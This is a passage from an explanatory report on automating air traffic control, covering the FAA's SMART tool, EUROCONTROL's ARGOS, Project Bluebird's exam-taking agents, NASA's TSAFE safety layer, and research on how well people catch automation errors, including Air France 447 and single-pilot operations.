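The expansion came on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats asked the FAA for the evidence behind the expansion. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, they also asked what would happen in an outage and raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace. If those reports are true, they matter more than the schedule, because the agency and the builder both rely on those employees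 as the human check.

The FAA's results up to the expansion are small. It says SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes (about 30 hours in total) and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The 180 flights average fewer than four a day, in a region where Reagan National alone can land more than 30 aircraft an hour. The agency's best example, in Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. None of these figures measures how often SMART's recommendations were bad or how often staff rejected them.

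Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, defended the expansion at a House hearing on 1 December. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he said airlines had asked to try SMART on routes outside the capital region and the agency was still validating it with them. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights to divert from Reagan National. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around it. When Hank Johnson, a Democrat from Georgia, asked which benchmarks showed the tool was ready to expand, Bedford named none.

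Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, doubted the claim that SMART leaves controllers' work unchanged. He said the aviation unions would be saying so too if it were true, but "we are hearing the opposite".

The FAA is probably right that SMART can't send one aircraft into another, because it doesn't feed information directly into the control system. The agency ruled it out as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on 13 November for the same reason. A bad flow decision can still do harm by giving one controller too many aircraft. Before the 2025 collision, the Washington tower was taking arrivals at a rate its feeder facility thought too high, and people had set that rate without help from software. The controllers who receive the traffic are the ones who would notice such a mistake, so it was a poor idea to leave their union out of the testing.

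### ARGOS: full automation for easy traffic

Tools that help controllers keep aircraft apart are at an earlier stage. Unmanned Airspace reports that eight controllers in the European research project JARVIS tried a digital assistant that helps them resolve conflicts between aircraft. ARGOS, a prototype for EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht, is more ambitious. The centre controls the airspace above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany.

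Today's tools at Maastricht only detect conflicts. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, ARGOS would show controllers every conflict-free solution, propose the best ones, and in some conditions, such as night traffic, carry them out by itself.

In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, who leads the centre's technical development, explains why Maastricht wants to start by fully automating easy traffic. Software would handle separation alone in "basic" situations, controllers would keep the complex ones with software support, and the basic category would gradually grow. Hendrickx argues that handing over more tasks in all traffic, a little at a time, inevitably leads to a stage in which software makes most of the decisions while people monitor it, and the centre would rather skip that stage.

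The plan is attractive because nobody has to watch a machine that is nearly always right. Its weak point is that ARGOS itself would classify traffic as basic or not, which Hendrickx lists among its tasks. If ARGOS mistook a non-basic situation for a basic one, it would handle that situation with no controller working on it.

ARGOS keeps larger distances between aircraft the further ahead it looks:

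- 5 nautical miles now
- 6 miles for a position one minute ahead
- 8 miles for a position eight minutes ahead

A jet at 450 knots flies 60 miles in eight minutes, so a 5 per cent error in its predicted speed would use up the three extra miles. To improve these predictions, the developers train models of climb rate and speed on past flights, using factors such as aircraft type, airline and temperature.

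Clearances would go to the crew by data link. The ground system would then use data from the aircraft to check what it was about to do. It would compare a new level with the altitude selected in the cockpit, and a new route with the path the flight computer reports it will fly. This check is better than a readback because it catches a pilot who understood the clearance but dialled the wrong number. It can't catch an error in the clearance itself, because the aircraft's data will match the clearance.

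The project's legal study, as summarised by Hendrickx, is consistent with this. It describes liability moving from operators to organisations and manufacturers, and the question changing from whether somebody was negligent to whether the product was defective.

ARGOS was not yet in operation when Carvell and colleagues wrote about it in early 2026. They call it the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions and note that it uses hand-built methods, not the latest AI techniques. In the centre's review of 2025, published in January (EUROCONTROL, 2026), director Peggy Devestel lists automation among the technologies the centre is keen to explore but does not mention ARGOS. Controllers separated all 1.83 million flights the centre handled in 2025, and it plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years.

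### Project Bluebird: software takes the trainees' exam

Researchers usually test this kind of software on simplified traffic problems they devise themselves. Project Bluebird, which NATS runs with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, instead gave two programs the practical exams from the first course that NATS trainees take. The British regulator's requirements determine what the five-month course covers. Trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional piece of airspace, and then face exercises they haven't seen.

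The researchers rebuilt those exercises in their own simulator, used the first set to train the programs, and kept the exams hidden. They spent a year in workshops with controllers and instructors deciding which parts of the syllabus a machine should be tested on.

The two programs, or agents, work differently. Hawk follows rules that the team drew from expert interviews and training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon describes each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, then repeatedly varies the paths, favouring the versions that score best on safety and efficiency.

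Each agent sat three thirty-minute exams. An instructor watched each exam, wrote a report, and graded four competencies on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the reports and gave one verdict per competency. There is no fixed pass mark, but a candidate has to be satisfactory in everything to pass. A small, isolated mistake rarely fails a candidate, but a pattern of mistakes can.

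| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (handing aircraft on as agreed) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk improved because its developers could act on what the instructors wrote. In January, three aircraft did not reach the levels the next controllers expected, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor also thought Hawk's plans were short-term. The team changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level.

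To measure how well instructors agree, the researchers had at least seven of them grade each of 19 half-hour runs, some performed by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That is moderate, so other instructors could have given a borderline run a different grade. The instructors agreed about as well on the agents as on the humans, which suggests that unfamiliar machine behaviour didn't confuse them. The verdict on safety was the same all three times.

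The exams did not test human factors or communication, two competencies that human trainees need. Communication includes responding to pilots' requests, but the agents sent their instructions through the simulator's software interface without speaking to anyone. We can therefore infer little from the results about how Hawk or Falcon would handle a pilot who said "unable".

### Why Hawk failed safety without losing separation

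Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, but the assessor failed both because they had not *ensured* separation. The assessor's comments on Hawk list six such failures and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk had apparently tried to fix by assigning headings afterwards.

NATS trainees learn to make clearances *fail-safe*, so that separation holds without further instructions, even if the flights don't go quite as predicted. Suppose flight A is level at 30,000 feet and its pilot wants to climb to 36,000. Flight B is level at 34,000 feet and will cross A's path in four minutes. A program that predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute can immediately clear A straight to 36,000 feet, since A should be 2,000 feet above B when they cross.

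If A's crew start climbing a minute late, and their heavy aircraft climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, they will have climbed 3,600 feet by the time they reach the crossing. A will be at 33,600 feet, 400 feet below B.

A well-trained controller would stop A at 33,000 feet until B had passed, so a slow climb would only waste some fuel. Or the controller could turn B to pass behind A and clear A to climb only once B was safely on its new heading.

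The order of those last two instructions determines how much trouble a refusal causes. If the software clears A to climb first, with B's turn due a minute later, B's crew may answer that they can't turn because of a storm. A is by then climbing towards their level, and somebody has to resolve the conflict quickly. If the software instructs B first and the crew refuses, it can leave A where it is. An agent that isn't fail-safe depends on pilots complying, so it takes away their freedom to refuse even though nobody decided that it should.

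Both agents would have received full marks if they had been scored only on losses of separation. This seems to me the most useful result of the exercise, and it came from instructors who knew what to look for.

Bluebird's next trial was due in 2026. According to Aerospace America, the partners planned to give an agent live data on real traffic, have it send instructions only to digital copies of the aircraft, and compare its performance with that of the human controllers at Swanwick, in southern England. The trial would put nobody at risk, but the simulated aircraft would diverge from the real ones once the agent and the controllers gave different instructions. The result would therefore depend partly on how well the simulator predicted what the real crews would have done.

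### NASA's automated airspace and its separate safety layer

The most fully worked-out proposal for software that sends its own instructions is the Automated Airspace Concept, which Heinz Erzberger, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed more than twenty years ago. He developed it because the number of aircraft one controller can track limits how many can share a section of airspace. Software would take over the separation of aircraft that had data link, while controllers would look after the others and deal with weather, emergencies and unusual requests.

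A computer on the ground predicts the paths of all aircraft up to about 20 minutes ahead and looks for pairs that will come too close. When it finds one, it tries a manoeuvre a controller might choose, such as a new level or a turn, then calculates the complete resulting path and checks it against all other traffic. If the new path causes another conflict, it tries a different manoeuvre. From those that work, it picks one that causes little delay and sends it to the cockpit by data link. The crew load it into the flight computer and accept it.

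That program has to be large and complicated, and large programs contain mistakes. Erzberger therefore added a much simpler program called TSAFE, which runs separately and checks only the next two or three minutes of flight. If two aircraft are about to lose separation for any reason, including an error in the main program, TSAFE sends one of them a simple change of heading or level without calculating an efficient route, and TCAS remains as the last layer of protection.

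For two jets meeting head-on at 450 knots each, closing at 15 miles a minute, the layers act at very different distances:

| Layer | Time before they meet | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|
| Main program | Up to 20 minutes | Up to 300 nautical miles |
| TSAFE | About 3 minutes | About 45 miles |
| TCAS order | About 36 seconds | About 9 miles |

The time available also determines how dangerous it is for a pilot to refuse an instruction. A crew who reject the main program's route 15 minutes out cause no danger, because the computer can work out another. A crew who reject TSAFE's turn with two minutes left may have only the collision alarm to protect them. It is sensible that the instructions that are hardest to refuse safely come from the simplest program, which is the easiest to test thoroughly. The layers aren't fully independent, though, because TSAFE and the main program normally rely on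 the same transponder heights as TCAS.

NASA tested versions of this idea with controllers in simulators, adding more automation each time. *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* (Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, 2011) describes simulations from 2010 in which the automated system moved dense traffic efficiently and on schedule. It did less well at short range, where some conflicts that appeared late ended in a loss of separation, particularly when aircraft were climbing or descending through complicated traffic. The team then worked to improve the tools and reran the same scenarios.

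In the simulations, more aircraft flew into storm cells when storms were growing and the software was also trying to hold aircraft to a tight schedule. Real crews would probably have seen those storms on their own radar and refused some of the routes, and each refusal would have created a new conflict for the software to solve in already dense traffic.

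## How well people catch the errors of automation

Whenever software writes instructions or acts on them, its designers leave somebody to catch its mistakes, such as a traffic manager reviewing a new route, a controller watching the screen or a pilot who can press "UNABLE". For that check to succeed, the person has to

- notice that something is wrong,
- judge correctly what to do about it,
- do both before it is too late, and
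- have a control that works.

A check can be weaker than it looks. If it had four parts that all had to succeed, and each succeeded nine times in ten independently of the others, the whole check would succeed only about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66).

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI systems in general in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They argue that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

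### Answering an instruction and watching a machine

Checking a controller's instruction is fairly easy for a pilot, because the radio call marks the moment to decide and the aircraft continues as before until the pilot acts.

A person who supervises a machine that is already acting gets no signal when it goes wrong. Its mistakes can look like normal operation, and they take effect unless the supervisor steps in.

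Most experiments on automation study people supervising it, so they probably understate how well pilots check spoken instructions. But the two jobs become more alike as software improves. A pilot who has pressed "WILCO" (will comply) for hundreds of faultless computer-written messages may well read the next one much as a supervisor glances at a screen.

### Noticing

People are poor at noticing a machine's failures when it is usually right and they have other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) established this with an experiment in which 40 people flew a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system caught a steady proportion of malfunctions for some participants and switched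 between good and poor detection every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were substantially worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the system was. So the participants could spot the failures, but they had stopped looking because their other tasks needed attention and the system seemed to be working.

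In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

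Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others. The aid was right on 88 events, but the students got about five of those wrong. They responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 on which the aid failed. An aid acting without supervision would have scored almost the same, so the students' supervision added very little accuracy.

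Experienced controllers can also miss the errors of automation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers on simulated traffic in which pilots chose their own routes. An aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

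There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft had lost separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 even though the controllers' conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers have limited time to look at the screen, so examining a conflict the tool has flagged leaves them less time to look for others. If that is right, even a tool that works as designed can make controllers less likely to find the conflicts it doesn't flag.

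### Judging

People can look at the right thing and still make the wrong decision about it. Researchers call the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it, or against other evidence, *automation bias*. The students in Skitka's experiment obeyed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong orders, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that about 82 per cent of its orders were right when the true figure was 94 per cent. Scepticism about a machine evidently doesn't make people check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more mistakes of both kinds.

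Professional pilots are also prone to automation bias. In the 1998 study *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated scenarios in which automated cues were missing or false. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, and a pilot with such a memory would sincerely report having checked.

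More recent work with AI advisers gives similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
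|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. They were reading the kind of image they read for a living, without the urgency of a possible midair collision.

People can also err by rejecting good advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn recorded how controllers solved conflicts in a simulator, then later showed them similar conflicts with solutions the controllers believed came from software. Some were the controller's own earlier solutions, and controllers rejected some of those too. Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017) explores whether controllers accept software more readily when it solves problems the way they do.

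Most conflicts have several safe solutions, and a controller may choose a different one on another day, so the rejections may not reflect prejudice against machines. Rejecting a safe solution does little harm if the controller has a good alternative. The larger worry is that a controller who rejects safe proposals out of personal preference has no particular skill at rejecting dangerous ones.

False alarms also lead people to reject correct warnings. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the proportion of false alerts rose, they complied less often and did better at the tracking.

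A second person is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Skitka repeated the experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The partner in each pair helped monitor the screen while doing multiplication problems. The pairs missed as many events and obeyed as many wrong orders as the people working alone. Two-pilot crews also made these errors in a companion NASA experiment.

Pilots sometimes defer to controllers they doubt, even when their own instruments show the danger. The students in Skitka's study also had independent evidence on the same screen and often didn't use it. Separate information protects a crew only if something prompts them to look at it.

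### Having time

Expert controllers can take minutes to detect an abnormal event. In her testimony on the Washington collision, Homendy cites a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues that tracked how tower controllers scanned their surroundings. The controllers detected an abnormal event an average of 14 to 204 seconds after it began, depending on the event.

Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each get 3.5 nautical miles closer in 14 seconds and 51 miles closer in 204 seconds. NASA's TSAFE, the simple safety program in Erzberger's design, would act about 180 seconds before a collision. If a controller detected a conflict between airliners as slowly as those tower controllers detected the hardest events, TSAFE would have to act before the controller noticed the conflict. The comparison is rough because towers and en route centres differ, but it suggests that a controller's veto over software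 is much more useful ten minutes before a collision than two minutes before.

When controllers issue a clearance or hear a readback, they think about that aircraft and give less attention to the others. In the last two minutes before the Washington collision, the controller and the pilots on his frequencies made 29 transmissions. Just before the conflict alert, he was dealing with a medical helicopter about 16 miles west of the airport. The Army helicopter's crew had also said they would keep clear of the jet, so he expected them to, and people are slow to notice departures from what they expect.

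High workload makes this worse. The controller said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, when he was handling about ten aircraft, and that he would have asked for a separate helicopter controller if two more helicopters had arrived. The NTSB found no guidance in the tower's procedures or training documents on how or when controllers should ask for relief.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied what happens when software acts on conflicts as well as detecting them. They trained 204 students to control simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet.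 In both groups, the software missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

Students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to fix the conflicts it missed, but were about as likely to fix them eventually. The two jets above would close three miles in that time. Students in both groups were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. Controllers are least likely to catch automation's mistakes when they are busy, which is also when it helps them most.

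Some of the finer results are uncertain. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people reacted more slowly after their trust in the software rose, but in this one, rising trust went with catching more of the conflicts the software missed. The students were also novices working with a median of eight aircraft on the screen, so the 12 seconds is evidence of a delay, not an estimate of how long a professional would take.

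A pilot who receives an instruction is spared this search, though a collision advisory still leaves very little time for judgement.

### Having a control that works

The last part of a check is mechanical, and designers can test it before anyone flies. The check on MCAS failed at this step as well as at earlier ones, because the cutout switches also disabled the electric trim that the crew needed.

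Controllers direct aircraft by radio. If software sends a bad turn instruction straight to an aircraft, the controller has to find a gap on the frequency, speak, and wait for the pilot to answer and fly something else. The controller's veto would fail if the transmission were blocked, as part of the controller's last instruction was over the Potomac. A "cancel" button beside the software's message would be better, but only until the aircraft began to turn.

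A working control does not make up for failure in the other parts. In the best-known example, the crew could have saved their airliner by pushing the nose down.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night, over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a simpler mode without the usual protection against a stall.

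The fault was mild. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, and the crew could have kept the aircraft safe by leaving its attitude and engine power roughly unchanged. But the pilot flying pulled the nose up and held it there. The aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

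The warning then misled them. The aircraft was flying so slowly, at such a steep angle to the air, that the computers rejected the angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but didn't work out what was happening in time. The aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

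The crew noticed the disconnection at once and had a control that worked. They also had some time, though less than the four and a half minutes suggests, because recovery became harder as the aircraft fell. But they failed to judge what the aircraft was doing. The autopilot had flown it for hours, then disconnected in the dark when the instruments were least reliable. France's accident investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there.

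Gaube and colleagues call this kind of takeover "handover" and treat it as the least demanding form of oversight, because the person doesn't have to discover that the machine has reached its limit. The person still needs enough awareness of the situation to take control safely, and Air France 447 shows how hard that can be when the handover itself is the warning.

### How skills fade

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) lists lost skill among the reasons people cope badly when automation fails, along with failing to notice the fault and failing to understand it. People get worse at a task when they stop doing it.

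Pilots who rely heavily on automation don't lose all their flying skills at the same rate. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reported on a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

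The human check on automation depends on pilots recognising when an instrument has failed. An airline that gives its pilots an hour of hand-flying on a clear day may be exercising a skill that lasts while neglecting this one, which fades. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 paper that recommends that surgeons adopt aviation's approach, notes that FAA guidance tells airlines both to keep pilots practising manual flight and to have them continuously check that the automation's output is reasonable.

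Controllers are likely to face the same problem. In simulated traffic, people who are better at spotting conflicts by hand also step in faster and more accurately when automation fails, although this skill explains only part of the difference in their performance. Maastricht's plan to let software handle the easy traffic would leave controllers with the hard traffic and less of the routine work that now maintains their skills. The centre could make up for this with simulator time, as airlines do, but that would cost money.

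### Keeping the person involved

One remedy is to leave people more of the work. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people watching a system whose reliability changed every ten minutes caught more of its failures than people watching one whose reliability was constant. Designers wouldn't deliberately make a safety system less reliable, but they could hand tasks back to the person from time to time.

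It is less certain whether hands-on work itself makes people more alert. In some early experiments, people who controlled a simple tracking task noticed changes in it faster than people who only watched. But in a jet simulator, those who only watched were quicker to notice the aircraft straying from its heading or pitch.

Wickens concludes from the broader evidence that more automation gives better results when it works and worse results when it fails. A pooled analysis of 18 experiments supports him. In one of his examples, people moved a simulated robot arm by hand without guidance, by hand along a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials with correct guidance, the line led into a table. The autopilot group coped worst, while the people steering along the line did little worse than those without one.

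Software that advises and leaves the action to people can also fail badly. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, gave 192 people simulated traffic with highlighting, automatic resolution, or both, and made the automation fail once. When automatic resolution failed but the highlighting still worked, people caught the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those who had automatic resolution alone. But the rate of missed failures was 42 percentage points higher among people who had only highlighting than among people who had only automatic resolution.

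The likely reason is that highlighting draws people's attention to some parts of the screen and away from the rest. A controller with six coloured pairs in view may look at only those six, while one whose software had proposed nothing might scan the whole screen. The result doesn't overturn the pooled analysis, but it means that keeping a person in charge of the decision is not enough when the software still determines what the person sees.

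### Showing the evidence or explaining the advice

Displays help most when they show people the facts the software uses. Wickens describes experiments with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. Software advised them how to resolve conflicts, and its advice was perfect for several rounds of traffic before it recommended a manoeuvre that would have put the aircraft in conflict with a third aircraft. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their heights. An ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, so the controller has to work out vertical conflicts from numbers.

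Participants without the side view did badly when the aid first failed. The side view prevented much of that drop in performance, and also helped a little when the aid was right. It let participants see the third aircraft for themselves.

Showing people how an aid works has a weaker record. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an aid recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right, and some participants could see more of how it worked. When its advice was wrong, they followed it 60.6 per cent of the time, against 51.3 per cent for the other participants. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment gives no sign that transparency made people better at rejecting bad advice. Participants followed correct advice more often, about 75 per cent of the time, so they weren't following blindly. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and it takes time to read,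 so a controller would probably gain more from a display of the third aircraft than from a written explanation of the turn.

### Training, and deciding first

Telling people to be careful does very little. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, telling participants that they must verify the aid's orders, rather than that they could, did not significantly reduce errors. Neither did showing the word "Verify" beside every order. Participants who learned about automation bias and the mistakes it causes obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong orders on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The lesson had no effect on how often they missed events that the aid failed to announce.

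The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in individuals or in teams, and that practice alone doesn't cure complacency. This fits Skitka's figures if "prevent" means "eliminate". One lesson cut wrong obedience by about a third, which is worthwhile, but people who have had the lesson still follow more than two wrong orders in six, which is far too many for a final safeguard.

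In the 1998 simulator study, the researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for the result, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

A more promising idea is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found this effect in classroom scenarios. Early advice shapes how people understand the problem as well as the answer they choose. A controller could similarly choose a turn, then see the software's choice and reconsider if the two differ. That would take nearly as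 long as working without the software, so it suits a route change fifteen minutes ahead much better than a turn needed within two minutes.

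## Checks on an aircraft that needs no pilot's consent

Asking people to decide before they see the software's answer helps only if they get to decide. Under direct machine control, the aircraft may be turning before anyone has read the command. Something else then has to do the job of a pilot who can refuse, comparing the command with facts the sender didn't have, stopping it if it is dangerous, and helping find an alternative.

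| Check | Information it has | How fast it acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot on board | The weather and the aircraft's condition, but little about the traffic | Seconds, if alert | The pilot dozes, collapses or makes a mistake that nobody catches |
| Remote pilot for one aircraft | Whatever the aircraft's sensors send down | Seconds, plus the delay on the link | The link drops, or somebody jams it |
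| One supervisor for many aircraft | A summary of each, and detail on one at a time | Seconds for the first aircraft, much longer for the tenth | Several aircraft need help at once |
| On-board independent monitor | Only the hazards that its sensors and maps cover | A fraction of a second | The hazard isn't in its data, or its data are wrong |
| Certification alone | What the designers and testers foresaw | Before the flight only | A situation nobody tested |

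### One pilot in the cockpit

European rules generally require two pilots on commercial flights with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two alternatives. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly the whole way. The European regulator, EASA, hired the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit throughout.

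A lone pilot keeps most of the power to refuse instructions, but has nobody to check their decisions. They can still see a storm, read the fuel gauges and disconnect the autopilot. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes experiments in Airbus simulators in which one pilot flew alone for part of the cruise. One pilot, dealing with a passenger's medical emergency, made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back to the cockpit.

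The second pilot also notices when the first is no longer fit to fly. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A flight attendant could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but would usually take much longer to notice a problem, and cargo flights may not have an attendant.

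The sleeping pilot is a poor backup. People think badly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and a jet at 450 knots flies more than 260 nautical miles in that time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake, understand what has happened and put on a mask. The lone pilot also can't leave the seat during a planned segment of 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

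In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot resting. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part. Also, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently show that flying with only one pilot awake is as safe as flying with two. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the finding applies to today's cockpits. EASA wants new cockpit technology before it goes further. It told reporters that a rule change for flights with only one pilot was "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*.

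Flying the whole way with one pilot is a harder problem, because a pilot who collapses just after take-off leaves no time to wake anybody. According to Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, the aircraft would have to detect the collapse almost instantly, continue or abandon the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. In practice, a single-pilot airliner has to be able to fly itself. The pilot would be there to make the decisions that the designers hadn't foreseen, after hours with very little to do.

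### A remote pilot and the link

A remote pilot flies from a ground station over a radio or satellite link, which carries pictures and instrument readings down and the pilot's commands up. The pilot can't smell smoke or feel ice shaking the wings, and learns of either only if the aircraft has a sensor that detects it.

A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, which orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down. The remote pilot therefore sees the aircraft as it was a quarter of a second ago, and the reply takes another quarter of a second to arrive. At 450 knots, the aircraft covers more than 100 metres in that half second. Compressing and decoding the pictures adds further delay.

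This delay hardly matters when a pilot is refusing a new route, but in a gusty landing a late correction can make a bank worse. Designers therefore leave the second-by-second flying to the onboard autopilot, and the remote pilot gives it headings and heights.

If hills, a broken antenna or a jammer cut the link, nobody can refuse anything. The aircraft then follows a procedure that its operator stored before the flight. For example, it might

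1. wait a minute or two for the link to return,
2. carry on along its last approved route,
3. circle at a chosen point, and
4. land at a chosen airport.

The aircraft can also transmit code 7400 on its transponder, which tells controllers that it has lost its control link. They can't give it instructions, so they move other aircraft out of its way. The fixed procedure is useful mainly because controllers can look it up and predict where the aircraft will go.

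Crews who lose their radios also follow fixed rules, but they can still steer around a thunderstorm on the planned route. An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its control link will fly into the storm unless its own software can detect and avoid it.

An aircraft can also lose its link while receiving false navigation signals. Attackers can *jam* satellite navigation by drowning out the signal, or *spoof* it by sending a false one that makes the aircraft calculate the wrong position. An aircraft that has lost its link and accepted a false position will follow its stored route in the wrong place. Rutten and colleagues note that manufacturers are developing protection against both attacks but, understandably, don't publish how it works.

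### One supervisor for many aircraft

The researchers dismiss giving each airliner its own ground pilot from take-off to landing, because this would save no money compared with a second pilot on board and would make it harder for the two pilots to talk to each other. It does save money to have one ground pilot supervise several flights and help whichever needs it.

That works while problems arrive one at a time. Suppose a supervisor has ten aircraft and needs two minutes to understand and solve a problem on each. If a line of storms blocks all ten routes at once, the last aircraft waits 18 minutes before anyone looks at it. At 450 knots, it will have flown 135 nautical miles by then.

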